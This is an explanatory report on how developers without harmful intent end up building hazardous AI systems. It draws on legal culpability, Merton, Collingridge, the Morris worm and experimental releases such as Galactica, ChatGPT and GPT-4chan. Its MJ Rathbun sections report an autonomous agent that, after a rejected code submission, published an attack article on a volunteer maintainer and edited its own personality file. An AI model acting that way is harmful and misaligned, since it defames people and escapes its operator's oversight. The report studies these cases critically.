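# Why hazardous AI systems get built by people who never intended harm

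## What it means to build a hazard without intending harm

Many hazardous AI systems come from people who did not want anyone to get hurt. A hazardous system is software or a model that can seriously harm people through failure, misuse or its own actions, whatever its maker intended. Its makers may be hobbyists or employees of a large company, and their motives range from curiosity to the hope of making AI safer. Sociologists and legal scholars have long studied how harmless aims lead to harmful results, and several ideas that help explain this for AI are decades older than the AI industry.

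A case from February 2026 shows the pattern. An anonymous person set up an AI agent, a system in which a model uses tools to act over many steps with little supervision, to fix bugs in open-source scientific software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, turned down its code. The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him, as Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said they had neither asked for the attack nor read it before it was published. When the agent reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The file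 that set the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but contained nothing about hurting people. The harm was modest, but the case is useful because the operator said so much about how it happened.

### Four states of mind

"They didn't mean any harm" can mean several different things, and criminal law has precise terms for them. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for American criminal statutes, defines four levels of culpability. People act purposely when causing the harm is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that harm is "practically certain" to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should be aware of such a risk but are not. An ordinary misjudgment is neither reckless nor negligent,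 because both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

For developers, a slightly different division is more useful. Some intend harm, such as people who write software to steal from bank accounts. Others foresee harm and accept it to get something they want. This second group combines the Code's knowing and reckless actors, because developers are seldom practically certain of harm and nearly always weigh a probability. A third group could have found out about the harm but didn't look. A fourth couldn't have known, because nobody could have at the time. This report excludes deliberate harm and mainly concerns the second and third groups. Being unable to know matters mostly as a defence, which developers raise sometimes with good reason and sometimes without. None of these terms implies a crime.

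Philosophers disagree about how much blame people deserve for failing to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that he takes for a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks the arm of the woman standing on it. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. Telling an agent not to ask looks like a good example. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that people deserve blame for a benighting act only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, which would excuse a great many people. Their critics answer that it would also let anyone escape blame by taking care not to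 think about the question. The dispute matters less for preventing harm than it might seem, because the earlier act is easier to change. An operator who cannot foresee a particular attack on a particular volunteer can still decide to read what the agent writes before it goes online.

European Union law defines when a manufacturer could not have known about a defect. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It exempts a manufacturer who proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. The test also covers the period in which the product stays under the manufacturer's control, so a company that keeps updating a model on its own servers cannot rely only on what was known at launch.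 The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity, so many hobby projects will be exempt.

People also move from one state to another while a project runs. The operator was, by their own account, failing to look until the article about Shambaugh appeared. Then the agent reported the complaints, and the operator told it to "act more professional". The Shamblog points out that the operator kept it running for six days after the article appeared without ever explaining why. Ignorance might explain the operator's conduct before the agent reported the complaints, but it cannot explain what they did afterward.

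### Merton's five sources

In his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions, and named five sources of this failure.

The simplest cause of unintended harm is ignorance. People act without the knowledge they would need to forecast the results well, sometimes because nobody has it and sometimes because getting it would take more time than they can spare. People also make errors by misusing knowledge they do have. Merton thought a common error was to assume that what worked before will keep working in new circumstances. A team makes this error when it reuses a chatbot's safety tests for an agent that can send email.

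The "imperious immediacy of interest" is Merton's phrase for wanting an immediate result so badly that one doesn't consider any others. Growth targets and launch dates have this effect, and the pleasure of getting something to work can too. People acting on basic values don't consider the consequences because they think principle requires the act. Merton's example came from Max Weber's study of Protestantism: believers worked hard and lived thriftily as a religious duty, grew rich, and lost the austerity that had made them rich. A programmer committed to open publication can similarly publish without considering the consequences.

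A self-defeating prediction fails to come true because it changes what people do. Merton cited Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged the labour organising that helped to prevent it. The opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy that Merton described in 1948, is probably more important for AI, because people who believe that a race is under way start to race.

Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, a narrower term than "unintended", which has mostly replaced it. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects anticipates them but does not intend them. Merton later used the two words interchangeably, and much of social science followed. The broader term is convenient for anyone defending a decision, because "unintended consequences" sounds as though nobody foresaw them. Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences explain well why people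 fail to look for consequences or cannot know them. They explain much less about the developer who saw the risk and went ahead, which depends on incentives and on what the developer believed other people would do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A developer who looks carefully for harms may still miss them by looking too early. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are plain, but "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This happens because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. By then people have built other products, habits and livelihoods around the technology, and those who depend on it resist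 changes.

To keep technology under control, Collingridge advised giving up on predicting the future and preferring choices that are easy to reverse. He asked how long a mistake would take to discover and how much it would cost to correct, and he favoured many small units over a few huge ones because a society can change course more easily with small units. By that test, a model that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw is a better choice than one released with open weights. Open weights are a model's learned parameters published for download, so anyone can run or alter the model and nobody can recall it. Collingridge also held that competition makes correction harder, since rivals end up improving the same design and stop asking whether it was the right one. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to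 identify them beforehand or how they would get any influence.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with several decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but far from absolute. Regulators have done well where the way a technology does damage is familiar, even if the technology is new. A new type of engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where the risk can't be calculated exactly but a fairly small number of competent operators build in many layers of precaution. Early gene-splicing research went ahead safely after a pause, in a small scientific community that depended on public funds. The hard cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as the destruction of ozone by refrigerant gases, or risks that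 depend on how people respond to a technology, or technologies too loosely defined to regulate as one thing, among which the article lists artificial intelligence.

That placement seems right for AI as a whole, and much of the building is done by private companies and individuals who aren't bound by a public funder's conditions. Even so, not every AI harm is unforeseeable. The agent that attacked Shambaugh was new, but every newspaper editor knows the danger of publishing claims about a named person without reading them first.

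### From idea to response

A project passes through roughly five steps, and different causes act at different steps. Release means making a system available to people outside the team that built it or, for an agent that one person runs, letting it interact with strangers.

| Step | What the developer decides | Causes that act most strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Whether to start | Curiosity; the belief that tools are neutral, or that someone else would build this one anyway; the wish to get there before less careful people |
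| Building | What to test and what to leave for later | Pressure to grow; responsibility divided among many people; standards that slip |
| Release | Who gets the system, and on what terms | The label "experiment" or "preview"; rivals' launch dates; one person's power to publish alone |
| Spread | Often very little, because others now copy and adapt it | Irreversible publication; fast growth in users |
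| Response | Whether to repair, restrict or withdraw it | Revenue and users that depend on it; uncertainty about whose job it is |

With each step down the table, people know more but have less freedom to act on what they know, which is Collingridge's dilemma on the scale of one project. An ethics review before building starts may catch a bad idea, but reviewers have little evidence to work with. A lawsuit can draw on plenty of evidence but usually arrives after the harm, so it protects people mainly by influencing the next developer. The steps are less distinct in practice, since many companies release a system, watch what happens and rebuild it every few weeks.

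### What the cases can and cannot prove

Most evidence about why people build hazardous AI systems without intending harm comes from cases that writers chose because harm followed. Harmless projects rarely get written about. If nine in ten harmful projects began in curiosity, researchers still could not tell whether curiosity is dangerous without knowing what share of harmless projects began the same way, and that share may well be nine in ten too.

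The share of harms that come from careless projects depends heavily on how common those projects are. Suppose, for illustration, that careless projects cause harm one time in ten and careful ones one time in a thousand. If the two kinds are equally common, about 99 in every 100 harms come from careless projects. If careful projects outnumber careless ones by a thousand to one, only about 9 in every 100 do. An investigator who sees only the harms cannot tell which case applies.

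Knowing the outcome also distorts judgment of the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for drawbridge operators through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged beforehand, 24% wanted the precaution. Of those who judged as jurors after a flood, 56.9% said the city should have taken it, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). Instructions written to counteract hindsight, which some of these jurors received, made no significant difference.

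The wider research on hindsight is less solid than its fame suggests. In Baruch Fischhoff's founding experiment from 1975, people who knew how an episode had ended rated that ending as more likely all along. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful repetition, with 890 participants, and two failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one attempt to repeat a related experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, which succeeded with 608 people and an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. So the bias probably exists, but its size seems to vary a good deal with the setting, and it would be wrong to dismiss every criticism of a developer as hindsight. An outcome can also be legitimate evidence of how risky a decision was, and *Hindsight Evidence*, in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for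 never having considered systematically what a bad result reveals about that risk. As the invented numbers show, it may reveal a lot or very little, depending on how common careless decisions are.

Developers usually explain their motives afterwards, to an angry audience or a court. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote everything and there was no agent. These are one careful person's guesses, and he was the victim. But his reasons for doubt apply widely: the operator is anonymous, the full activity logs are not public, and anyone in that position has an incentive to play down their part. Merton warned in 1936 that it is hard to tell a true account of someone's purpose from a later rationalisation. Emails, test results and risk assessments from before the harm deserve more weight than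 interviews after it, although people who expect a lawsuit are careful about what they put in emails.

Better evidence would begin with counts of how many people run agents that publish without review and how many of those agents have attacked somebody. The second number means little without the first. Comparisons would help more. A study could compare two teams with similar systems, only one of which faced a launch deadline, or, better still, randomly assign developers to see a warning or not. Comparisons are also the only way to estimate a developer's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had this developer not acted. Anyone who argues that a rival would have released the same thing a month later is making a claim about that effect.

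The most practical way to evaluate an intervention meant to change developers' decisions, such as an ethics code or a lawsuit, is to measure outcomes before and after it. If a code-hosting site required a human to approve each post by an agent, researchers could count abusive posts in the months before and after the rule took effect. They would need to compare the results with a similar site that had no such rule, because models change every few months and abuse might have fallen anyway. They would also need to check whether operators were reading the posts or just clicking "approve".

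## Curiosity and the appeal of a solvable problem

Many projects start because somebody wants to know whether a thing can be done. Science depends on this curiosity, which is usually harmless. It becomes dangerous when a problem is so enjoyable to solve that people stop asking what the solution is for. With a good technical problem, people can often tell within minutes whether an attempt worked, because the program runs or the score rises. No such test can settle whether strangers will misuse a tool, and it may be years before the builder finds out. People therefore tend to drift towards the technical problem, without ever deciding that misuse doesn't matter.

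### "Technically sweet"

The best-known phrase for this attraction comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientific advisers that recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked likely to work, and Oppenheimer had stopped objecting. His record on the hydrogen bomb was one of the issues in 1954, when the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He explained there that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He thought the same thing had happened with the atomic bomb.

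Elsewhere in the hearing, Oppenheimer was more specific than in the line people often quote as a general confession about scientists. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, which also made it possible to argue that the country shouldn't want the weapon even if it could have it. The 1951 design left nothing technical to argue about, only the military, political and humane problems of what to do with the bomb once it existed. Yet Oppenheimer and five colleagues had already raised a humane objection in 1949, when they warned that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. That objection still applied in 1951, but opponents of the bomb could no longer also point to a bad design.

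Any team can reassure itself that its system doesn't work well enough to be dangerous, and so may not consider whether building it is ethical. By the time an engineer gets the system working well, everyone is excited and the ethical objections may still not have been raised. A simple precaution is to write down, while the system still works badly, which objections would apply if it worked well.

Oppenheimer's account is not neutral evidence, though. His accusers suspected disloyal motives behind his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to give a purely technical reason for changing his mind. He had also already lost the argument, because in January 1950 President Truman had ordered work on the weapon to continue.

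Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, who would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on technology that might be dangerous. By then Hinton had stopped doing so, and had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him as saying that short-term profits drive the research for company owners, while researchers work on whatever makes them curious. He says researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or to generate convincing videos.

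The video example is a good one because researchers and fraudsters both want videos that viewers can't tell are synthetic. In the same interview, Hinton listed fake videos among the misuses already happening. The two motives he describes also work together, since owners who want profits decide which curious people get salaries and computers. Still, this is one eminent insider's impression, and it fits some laboratories badly, because several of their founders began with the question about humanity's future that Hinton says researchers don't start from.

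### What engineers and researchers get credit for

Curiosity probably matters more because whole professions reward it. In *The Culture of Technology* (1983), Arnold Pacey, a British historian of technology, described the "technological imperative" as the lure of always pushing towards the greatest technical performance available. He thought that engineers prize virtuosity, or doing difficult things well, and that this often conflicts with economic aims and users' needs. One of his cases was the village hand pump in India. The pumps kept breaking down, and engineers treated this as a fault in the pump and worked on its design. But the pumps also needed somebody to maintain them, and redesign could not solve that organisational problem. The engineers were trying to help, but the part of the problem they knew how to solve took attention from the rest.

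*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, looked for the same priorities in machine learning. It examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and recorded which values each paper used to justify its work. Performance came up most often, and values such as generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for harm.

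These figures cover papers published before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The study also measured what researchers wrote, which is a poor guide to what they thought about. An author with only eight pages and reviewers who want benchmark scores may leave out worries that came up daily in the laboratory. But a student who learned by imitating these papers, which were among the most successful in the field, would have seen almost no discussion of harm.

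In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, linked computer-vision papers to the patents that cited them. They found five times as many papers leading to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. They also found that authors often avoided mentioning people and wrote about detecting "objects" that were human beings. This wording has an innocent origin, since an algorithm that finds a shape in an image works much the same way whatever the shape is. But the wording also makes it easy to work on tracking people for years without describing the work that way. The growth in patents is weaker evidence about motive, because the whole field expanded and companies became keener to patent.

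### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the Internet. A worm is a program that runs independently and sends working copies of itself to other computers. According to the Second Circuit's appeal opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris meant the worm to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered.

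Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. He knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm ask each machine whether it already held a copy. This created a new problem, because an administrator could keep the worm out by programming a computer to answer "yes" falsely. Morris solved it by having the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes".

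*The Internet Worm Program*, by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1988), is based on reverse-engineered code and describes the rule a little differently. Each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and a copy that skipped it never again helped thin out the others. Under either version, seventy repeat attempts on an infected machine would leave an average of about ten extra copies. With Spafford's random version, the number would usually fall between seven and thirteen.

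Those extra copies then tried to infect other machines, so the numbers compounded. Morris expected shutdowns, which typically happened every week or two, to clear the worm out before it built up. A simple model shows how far off he was. Suppose every reachable machine is already infected and shuts down once a week, and each lasting copy makes *r* repeat attempts in that week. Each copy then leaves *r*/7 new lasting copies before the shutdown removes it. The total holds steady only if *r* is seven, or one attempt a day. At seventy attempts a week, the total grows tenfold every week. The real worm was far more active, and its built-in pauses between rounds of guessing passwords and attacking other machines lasted two minutes at most.

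*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) lists one computer in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours, all from machines at Cornell. The worm was written so that about one copy in seven would keep running even if the computer was already infected. If every attempt had delivered a copy, that rule alone would have left about 32 copies running on that computer.

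Spafford thought the rule was probably the main cause of the overload, but other parts of the code made it worse. A copy that had lost the check and was due to quit first worked through part of its password list. Any error during the check made a copy permanent, and heavily loaded machines produced more failed connections, so the worm multiplied most on the machines it was already harming most. After twelve hours, a copy also erased its record of the machines it had infected and could attack them all again. At the University of Utah, the load on the gateway computer, which connected the campus to the wider network, reached 100. It was normally below 10 outside busy hours. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68. The worm reached fewer than 5% of the roughly 60,000 machines on the Internet, and dealing with it cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

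Morris had put his care into the interesting parts. The worm encrypted its text, disguised itself as an ordinary process and deleted its files from disk. Spafford found the rest of the code mediocre, with little sign of testing, and he thought the crude limits on growth pointed to "a lack of understanding rather than indifference". A full test would have been difficult, but simulating a few dozen machines would probably have revealed the runaway growth. Around 1980, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory had built worms to do useful work, and some got out of control during tests. The researchers described the experience in a computing journal in 1982, so Morris could also have read about the danger.

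Curiosity's role in the Morris worm is less certain than accounts usually suggest. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that a university commission thought the worm "may simply have been" the work of a hacker "completely absorbed with his creation". But on his lawyer's advice, Morris had declined to speak to the commission, so this was a guess. Spafford mentioned curiosity as one of several theories, including revenge and a wish to impress someone, and insisted that the code could not establish the motive.

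The commission also accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences. That seems fair, because Morris knew that extra copies could crash a computer and had designed a safeguard for that reason. He then weakened the safeguard to solve a different problem, without finding out what the change would do.

### The agent MJ Rathbun

The AI agent that attacked the Matplotlib volunteer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for operating such agents. Its operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software by itself. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, describes this "social experiment" in some detail. The operator had the agent schedule its own reminders to look for projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes and answer comments. The agent also kept a blog about its work,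 which let the operator follow what it was doing without handling messages. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

After that, the operator mostly watched. They described supervising the agent minimally, with "five to ten word replies" such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". The agent's personality file directed it to have strong opinions, "call things out" and champion free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else" was "fair game". The agent could edit this file itself. The operator could not say which version of the model had introduced or changed the line "Don't stand down", and assumed the file had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

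The dispute began over a small speed improvement to Matplotlib. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and written it up as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have. For that reason, and because the project required a human to be involved in any new code, he closed the agent's submission. The agent replied "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026) and linked to an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping, which it had published eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its article without his reply. The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects during the six days that the operator left it running.

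Shambaugh gives odds of 75% that the agent acted undirected, 20% that it was directed and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. If it was undirected, either the operator wrote a combative personality file or the agent made the file combative by editing it, and he suspects a mixture. The agent's round-the-clock activity supports the undirected account, as does the contrast between its polished prose and the operator's misspellings. However, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, which would have given an operator a reason to stage the attack, although Shambaugh thinks opportunists more likely created it. One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around it suggest a missing "not". In a March interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh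 still called the hands-off account "more probable than not".

If the operator ordered the attack, the talk of an experiment is mostly a cover story. If they didn't, curiosity probably led them to build something they could watch without supervising, and it may then have kept them watching. Shambaugh guesses that once the story spread, the operator was "too interested in seeing their social experiment play out" to switch the agent off. No evidence confirms this, but the temptation is easy to understand, because a curious person finds a system more interesting when it does something nobody expected, even if it hurts somebody.

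### How much curiosity explains

Curiosity alone cannot explain the worm, because many equally curious and skilled people never released one. Spafford could think of several dozen people who could have written a better and more damaging version, and he was sure they never would. The people who stopped the worm were just as absorbed in it. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue worked through the night taking captured copies apart, and Berkeley published the first measures to halt the spread within twelve hours of the worm's discovery. One of the Berkeley group later sent out the final repairs with a joke set of corrections to the bugs in Morris's code. They were enjoying themselves too, but they were studying a program that somebody else had already released, and their results went to people who needed them.

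Security research depends on this kind of curiosity, and the Cornell commission noted Morris's past efforts to improve computer security. Spafford passes on a second-hand report that Morris had told staff at Carnegie Mellon University about one of the flaws more than a year before the worm used it. The commission found no clear rules at the time about whether to report such flaws, and it did not blame Morris for keeping quiet about others. Someone who finds a flaw and has no good place to report it may be more tempted to demonstrate it in public. That doesn't excuse the worm, but it suggests that giving curious people a proper outlet will do more good than telling them to be less curious.

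Joseph Rotblat's career is evidence that a scientist can leave a fascinating problem. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on theirs. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason, but nearly all of them stayed. In his 1985 memoir, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat wrote that they most often cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and planned to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Oppenheimer gave a very similar explanation at his hearing. Rotblat was writing four decades later about people he had disagreed with, but he had less reason than Oppenheimer to make curiosity sound respectable.

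Rotblat also gave other reasons why his colleagues stayed on the project. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Rotblat may have differed from them because his reason for taking part depended on a fact he could check, and he acted when that fact changed. Someone who joins a project to find out whether it will work still has that reason to continue until it works.

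People in AI have ordinary motives too. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a party where he met a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen calls this an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times. The story is an anecdote, but someone who wanted to sound better could easily have said they were fascinated by the problem, and nobody could have checked.

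"I was curious" works well as an excuse because it admits to a quality that most people admire and suggests that the harm was an accident of discovery. Some computer professionals defended Morris by calling his worm a harmless experiment or a useful warning about security. The commission rejected the second defence because the weaknesses of Unix, the operating system on the affected machines, were already well known. It wrote that society "does not condone burglary on the grounds that it heightens concern about safety". Spafford warned that excusing such acts whenever someone claims to have meant no damage would encourage more of them.

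A claim of curiosity can be partly checked against what the person did. Someone who really wants to know how a system behaves will usually keep records, and someone who also cares about other people will arrange a way to stop it. Morris built no mechanism for halting the worm, and he released it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. When he saw it running out of control, though, he called a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for killing it. The congested network delayed them for more than a day. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent at any moment but left it running. Commenters on Hacker News noticed that the operator had also not kept track of changes to the agent's configuration, which fits badly with an experiment. Saving each version of the personality file would have taken almost no effort, and would probably have shown when "Don't stand down"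 first appeared.

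## Releasing risky systems as research, previews or experiments

MJ Rathbun's operator called the project a "social experiment" only after the agent had attacked somebody. Other developers label a system a "research preview", a "demo" or "experimental" when they release it, often sincerely, because they want to learn something. But the label also leads them to check the system less carefully, before anyone has shown that it is safer than a finished product.

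A research demo may involve only the team that built it, without the lawyers, safety staff and documentation writers who normally work on a product launch. The developer then warns the public that the system makes mistakes, which helps careful users but also makes them responsible for catching those mistakes. If a law or a company's own promise covers only finished products, the developer may decide that it doesn't yet apply to the preview. But anyone with a browser can open the preview, and people use it for homework or legal research as they would use any product.

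In medicine, calling something an experiment adds safeguards rather than relaxing them. Researchers first give an untested drug to a small number of volunteers who have agreed to the risk, under a plan that a review board has approved. Software developers also call their releases experiments, but mostly without limiting the number of users, getting their consent or submitting a plan to a review board.

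### Four public releases

Meta put a demo of Galactica, a language model for science, online in mid-November 2022. According to VentureBeat (2023), it advertised the model's ability to "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and write scientific code. Scientists who tried it found that it cited nonexistent papers and credited them to real authors. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems wrote that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", according to Vice. Searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters. Meta took the demo down after three days.

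Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said a year later that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that "suddenly people had a product expectation". Meta had encouraged that expectation by listing the jobs the model could do. Pineau accepted that the company had probably misjudged expectations and that it had released the model without a guide to responsible use. She also said Galactica made things up less often than other models of the time, so its error rate alone doesn't explain the outcry. The demo was up for three days, so few people can have come to rely on it, and the direct harm was probably small. After removing the demo, Meta said researchers could still have the model, and The Conversation noted that the code was still available to anyone.

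OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview", free to use while the company collected feedback. OpenAI warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and acknowledged that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it on launch day as "very much a research release", VentureBeat reported.

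OpenAI's staff seem to have believed this. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise the launch had happened. Some who knew bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days and an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The low guesses were understandable, because developers could already use similar models through OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI had trained this one to refuse many harmful requests. But the free chat window also attracted people who would never read a launch post. Employees joked about the phrase "low-key research preview" and had it printed on laptop stickers.

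Galactica and ChatGPT were released in the same month with similar descriptions and the same main fault, but Galactica lasted three days while ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing services ever. The companies' different promises probably explain some of the difference. People judged Galactica as a scientific authority and ChatGPT as an entertaining chatbot that admitted its limits. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that being honest about a system's faults does more to protect the developer's reputation than to protect users.

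OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription in February 2023, while the free version was still labeled a "research preview". In March, two New York lawyers filed a legal argument that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyer who had done the research said he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make up cases. The fine was reasonable, since lawyers have a duty to check their sources and OpenAI had published a warning about this fault. But the penalty fell only on the users, although the company also knew about the defect.

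Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, promised much less. In 2022 he trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on posts from /pol/, a board notorious for racist abuse on the anonymous forum 4chan. He then used the model to run bots that posted on the board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient. The regulars took several days to identify the bots, and Kilcher then adjusted them and sent them back, as Annette Vee recounts in *Automated Trolling*. He also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which later restricted access to it.

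Kilcher called the project a prank, though he also offered the bots' conversations to researchers. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, judged it by research standards and accused him of "human experiments without informing users, without consent or oversight", Fortune (2022) reported. In a comment preserved in the AI Incident Database, she wrote that there was "nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it behaves". Her main concern was that anyone could use it. Kilcher argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and vile language. That is a fair defence where the forum's regulars are concerned, but it doesn't address what somebody else might do with the downloaded model on a forum for teenagers.

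In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and called it "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and free users of the Gemini app got it within days. Google had not yet published a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before a full launch. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

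The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it contained little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was meeting them. Nobody has traced any injury to the missing card, but for about three weeks outsiders had no way to check the tests on a model that anyone could use. The model's experimental status doesn't fully explain the delay, because TechCrunch found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model already in general release, also had no card at that point.

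### Where research exemptions begin and end

None of these developers needed permission from a research ethics board. In the United States, the federal regulations on human subjects mainly apply to research that a federal department conducts or funds, so they usually do not cover YouTubers or companies that pay for their own releases.

Even an institutional review board with full authority over a project would not consider many of the risks posed by a hazardous AI system. Under section 46.111 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a board must find that a study minimises the risks to its subjects and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. But it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. If a university laboratory paid volunteers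 to rate scam emails written by a new model, the board would ask whether the emails might upset the volunteers and whether the laboratory would keep their details private. It would not be responsible for considering what swindlers could do with the model after publication.

The rule has a sensible purpose. Its example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and a board that could weigh such effects could block a study because its members disliked the likely findings. But the same wording also prevents the board from weighing the foreseeable misuse of a tool.

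The regulations protect "human subjects", roughly the people whom researchers study by dealing with them directly or by using their private information, so they may not cover a bystander whom an experimental system injures. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research with people, recommended that review boards identify and try to minimise risks to anyone a study is likely to expose to harm, even if that person is not a subject. It rejected the argument that worries about boards overreaching justify ignoring such people. The recommendation doesn't bind boards, but some universities have gone further on their own. Stanford, for example, set up a separate review of research's effects on society.

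The European Union's AI Act has two narrow research exemptions. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(6) exempts AI that people build and use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions.

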